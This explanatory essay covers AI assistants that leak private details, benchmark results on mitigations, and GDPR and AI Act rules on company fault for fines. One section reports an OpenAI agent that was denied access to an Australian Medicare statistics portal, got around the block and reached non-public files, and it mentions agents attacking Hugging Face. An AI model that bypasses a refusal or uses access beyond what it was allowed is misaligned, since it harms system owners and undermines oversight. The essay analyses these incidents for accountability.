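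This was also a stress test, and the agents received the contents of the applications as text. When Opus 4.7 had to operate the applications itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output. Fourteen runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the model clearly still leaked.

### Instructions, filters and training

Goel and Gurevych then tried three short instructions on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One told the agent to read only what the task required and leave out neighbouring items. Another gave it four criteria to apply, including whether the recipient should have the information. The third required it to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything.

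Without an instruction, the three models leaked in 51.7% of the requests they attempted, compared with 16% to 19% with one. The instructions also led them to include the required information 16 to 23 percentage points more often, so they didn't reduce leaks by making the agents withhold information indiscriminately. The improvement may be a little smaller than it looks, because the same three models had an average leak rate of about 44% in the main test.

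A separate filter did much worse. Another model, which wasn't given the task, checked each draft and removed whatever it classified as inappropriate. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of cases, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Like the ban on the word "surgery", the filter couldn't account for what the recipient needed.

Planning ahead seems more promising. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that considers, before acting, who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This reduced privacy failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, but it also made the agent less useful, to a degree that varied between models.

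The evidence on training is thinner. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason about these norms and measures leaks only among helpful answers, so that a model can't score well by refusing. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticizes earlier training methods for treating privacy as whether certain listed words or details appear in the output. A model trained that way could learn to avoid the listed details without learning why it shouldn't tell the client about Maria's surgery.

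For now, adding a sentence or two about the recipient is the easiest remedy supported by good evidence. Even with it, assistants leak information in about one in six attempted stress-test requests, which would be far too many for an assistant with access to medical files.

### Calculation or poor judgement

These agents seem to have leaked protected details through poor judgement rather than calculation. They had nothing to gain by leaking, because they could finish every task without those details, and they did their tasks better when an instruction made them leak less.

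On average, the 12 agents tested by Guo and colleagues leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. Medical conditions and treatment history were also among the better-protected types. The agents seem to recognise information that usually looks sensitive but give too little weight to who is receiving it, which is the mistake Nissenbaum warns against.

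Simple ignorance of the norms doesn't explain the failures either. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) found that models could identify the right norm when asked but still leaked private information when they acted. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios, although the researchers could read the correct judgement from its internal activity. A model that represents the norm internally but doesn't use it can't be excused as ignorant of it.

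In one run from the test by Goel and Gurevych, a user who was going out asked Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a quick message with what remained to Nora, who wanted a status update. The model noted that "All todos are unchecked, so all are remaining" and sent her all 12 items, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. Its reasoning at that point addressed which tasks remained but didn't mention what Nora needed to know. The user's request was loose enough that a hurried person might have done the same.

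Training may still create an incentive to disclose too much. If it rewards thorough answers, a model could learn to include everything it finds, even where this causes harm. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents also become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable when they see other agents disclose them.

In either case, it isn't useful to fine an assistant that has finished its training. The company that runs it can add the instruction, limit which calendars it reads and test it on sample emails, so it makes more sense to fine the company.

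### What a company must have done wrong

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the email example, the controller is Maria's employer. A controller is responsible for its own processing and for any done on its behalf, so the assistant's email counts as the employer's own conduct.

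*Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), is the leading case on when a controller deserves a fine. Deutsche Wohnen manages about 163,000 homes, mostly through subsidiaries. In June 2017, Berlin's data protection authority found that the group kept tenants' records in an archive without checking whether it still needed them. The authority asked the company to delete the unnecessary records by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons.

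In 2019 the authority fined it €14,385,000 for failing to take the necessary measures between May 2018 and March 2019, and added 15 small fines over particular tenants. A Berlin court closed the case in 2021 because the authority hadn't identified a person in the company's management who had committed the offence. On appeal, a higher court asked the CJEU whether an authority must first attribute the violation to a particular person. If not, it asked, is the violation itself enough for a fine, or must the company have been at fault?

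The CJEU answered that the authority need not identify an individual offender. A company is liable for infringements by its directors, managers and anyone else acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. But it can be fined only if it was at fault, meaning that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. According to the Court's announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring, a controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". It need not have realised that it was breaking the GDPR, as Berlin's authority, BlnBDI (2023), points out.

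In *Quoine*, the judges asked what the programmer actually knew. Under the GDPR test, a company is also at fault if it should have known that it was breaking the rules. A landlord that keeps old bank statements can't avoid a fine by saying it misread the regulation. It has a better argument if it took reasonable care but a hidden software fault kept copies it believed it had deleted.

This result wasn't obvious from the text of the GDPR. Article 83 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and, for the more serious violations, caps them at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent, but the article doesn't expressly forbid a fine when it was neither. Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU argued that member states could therefore allow fines without fault.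 The Court disagreed. According to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that represented Deutsche Wohnen, it found that none of the criteria in Article 83 points to liability regardless of fault.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act makes fault an explicit condition for fines. It allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules for such models, withholds information the Commission has requested, or denies it access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has had this power since August 2026. The CJEU's reading of the same words in *Deutsche Wohnen* will probably influence how courts interpret them here. The article applies to companies that provide the models, such as OpenAI and Google, so Maria's employer couldn't be fined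 under it for using one.

### The assistant's mistake and the company's fault

Suppose two companies use the same assistant and, at both, it tells a client about an employee's surgery, which neither company intended. The first company gave the assistant access to every manager's calendar, added no instructions and didn't test it. The second limited its access, told it to consider who would receive the information, tested it on several hundred old emails and corrected the failures.

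"The assistant didn't realise" is true in both cases but excuses neither company. The first was negligent, because published tests had already shown that such assistants overshare and that a short instruction helps. Those tests didn't measure how often its own assistant would leak, but they gave the company good reason to find out. The second company can reasonably argue that it did what it could. That argument would no longer hold if it learned of the leak and changed nothing, because it could easily foresee the next one.

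The GDPR lets an authority order the second company to change the assistant or stop using it, even without a fine. The *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment requires fault for fines, but it would make little sense to leave a leaking assistant running because nobody was to blame.

Fault also doesn't settle the size of the fine. Article 83 lists other factors, including the company's precautions, its cooperation, what it did to limit the damage, and whether it reported the violation itself. When *Deutsche Wohnen* returned to Berlin in June 2026, the regional court found that the company had acted intentionally, but such factors led it to cut the total from about €14.5 million to €900,000. *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that the court took into account the company's cooperation and its work on a technical solution.

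The prosecutors had asked for a fine of €7.3 million, according to Haufe's *DSGVO-Bußgeld gegen Deutsche Wohnen*, and the company's turnover would have allowed up to €28 million. The judge said the company could have started on a new system sooner. *Deutsche Wohnen kommt mit blauem Auge davon* adds that the court credited the company for hiring outside auditors, advisers and IT specialists, and considered that the GDPR was new at the time. The ruling was not yet final in June.

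A 94% reduction for an intentional violation seems generous. Credit for outside advisers makes sense if their work speeds up compliance, but it could also reward a company for commissioning reports while it keeps breaking the rule. By the deterrence condition for speeding fines, the penalty was too small to have prevented the delay if delaying saved the company more than €900,000.

### An explanation for the Medicare portal

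In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government website without permission. The site provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and is separate from the system that holds patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June when the portal denied it access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached files that were not public.

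OpenAI, not the agent, gave the public account of the incident. The company told reporters that its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information involved consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI discovered the incident in a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

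It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that the message went to a public email address of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, instead of a dedicated security contact.

The explanation didn't satisfy the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He said the portal had clearly told the agent no, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he calls the situation "obviously unacceptable" and says he is deeply disappointed by the delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. The government set up a task force, began a forensic investigation and considered whether to involve the police.

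In the terms used for the taxi, OpenAI's statement that it hadn't intended the actions is an excuse. It answers a charge of intent but not one of negligence. To answer a charge of negligence, the company would have to say what it had done to make its agents stop when a website refused them, and whether it had tested this before connecting them to the internet. Websites refuse requests all the time, so an agent's response to a refusal is an obvious thing to test, even though OpenAI couldn't have learned by 18 June from the attack on Hugging Face, which came later.

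The agent's mistake can't excuse OpenAI's late notice. OpenAI may not have known about the incident for the first few weeks, since its review hadn't started. It is responsible for the delay from the day somebody at the company recognised what had happened. The government may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

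EU law wouldn't decide this case. The portal is Australian, and if the agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names, it probably processed no personal data there. But a European authority would ask similar questions about a leak of patient records, and a company couldn't avoid a fine just by saying its models did something it didn't intend.

### Whether to require fault at all

Under strict liability, a company pays for a violation however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a company's assistant leaks 20 health details a year, and each leak does €500 of harm. An automatic check would cost €3,000 a year and reduce the leaks to five. Having a person read every email would cost another €20,000 and prevent the remaining five. Assume also that the authority detects every leak, sets the fine equal to the harm, and considers the automatic check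 sufficient care.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Harm from remaining leaks | Total cost to the company under strict liability | Total cost to the company under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Automatic check | €3,000 | €2,500 | €5,500 | €3,000 |
| Check and human reader | €23,000 | €0 | €23,000 | €23,000 |

The company does best to buy the automatic check under either negligence or strict liability, so strict liability doesn't make it more careful here. But the choice of rule does affect whether the company should use the assistant at all. If the assistant saves €4,000 a year in staff time, the company gains €1,000 by running it under negligence. That is less than the €2,500 of harm the assistant does to people like Maria. Under strict liability the company would have to pay for that harm, so it would switch the assistant off.

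Under strict liability, the authority also doesn't have to prove what the company should have known, which is hard when most of the evidence is in the company's own files. The GDPR eases this problem by requiring controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Under a negligence rule, the authority must also decide how much care is enough, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. If a company carefully tests an assistant in June and its supplier replaces the model in July, the same precautions may no longer work.

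The best argument against strict liability is that it discourages companies from reporting leaks. The Australian government's systems failed to detect the agent, and the government learned of the access only because OpenAI reported it. If a careful company faces the same fine as a careless one, it has good reason to keep quiet about a leak that nobody else will find. Under a negligence rule, it can report the leak, show that it took precautions and pay nothing. An authority could reduce the fine for companies that report under strict liability, but staying silent would still be cheaper unless the authority waived the whole fine or the company feared discovery.

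Strict liability is also harder to defend as a punishment. A fine under the GDPR is a form of blame, which a company that took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve. The extra fines wouldn't prevent leaks that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, but they might lead small companies to give up a worthwhile assistant. In the example, an assistant that saves €6,000 a year is worth its costs and harm, but a company might abandon it if it expected authorities to overestimate the harm.

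These objections apply mainly to fines, which are meant to punish and deter. Compensation has a different purpose. Maria's clients know about her surgery whether or not her employer was careful, and she did nothing to cause the leak, so there is a good case for making the employer compensate her regardless of fault and fining only companies that were careless. In the example, the company would pay €2,500 in compensation for the five remaining leaks, a loss the victims would bear under a negligence rule alone. Having to pay compensation would also give the company a reason to hide leaks again, so hiding one would need a separate penalty, larger than the compensation avoided.
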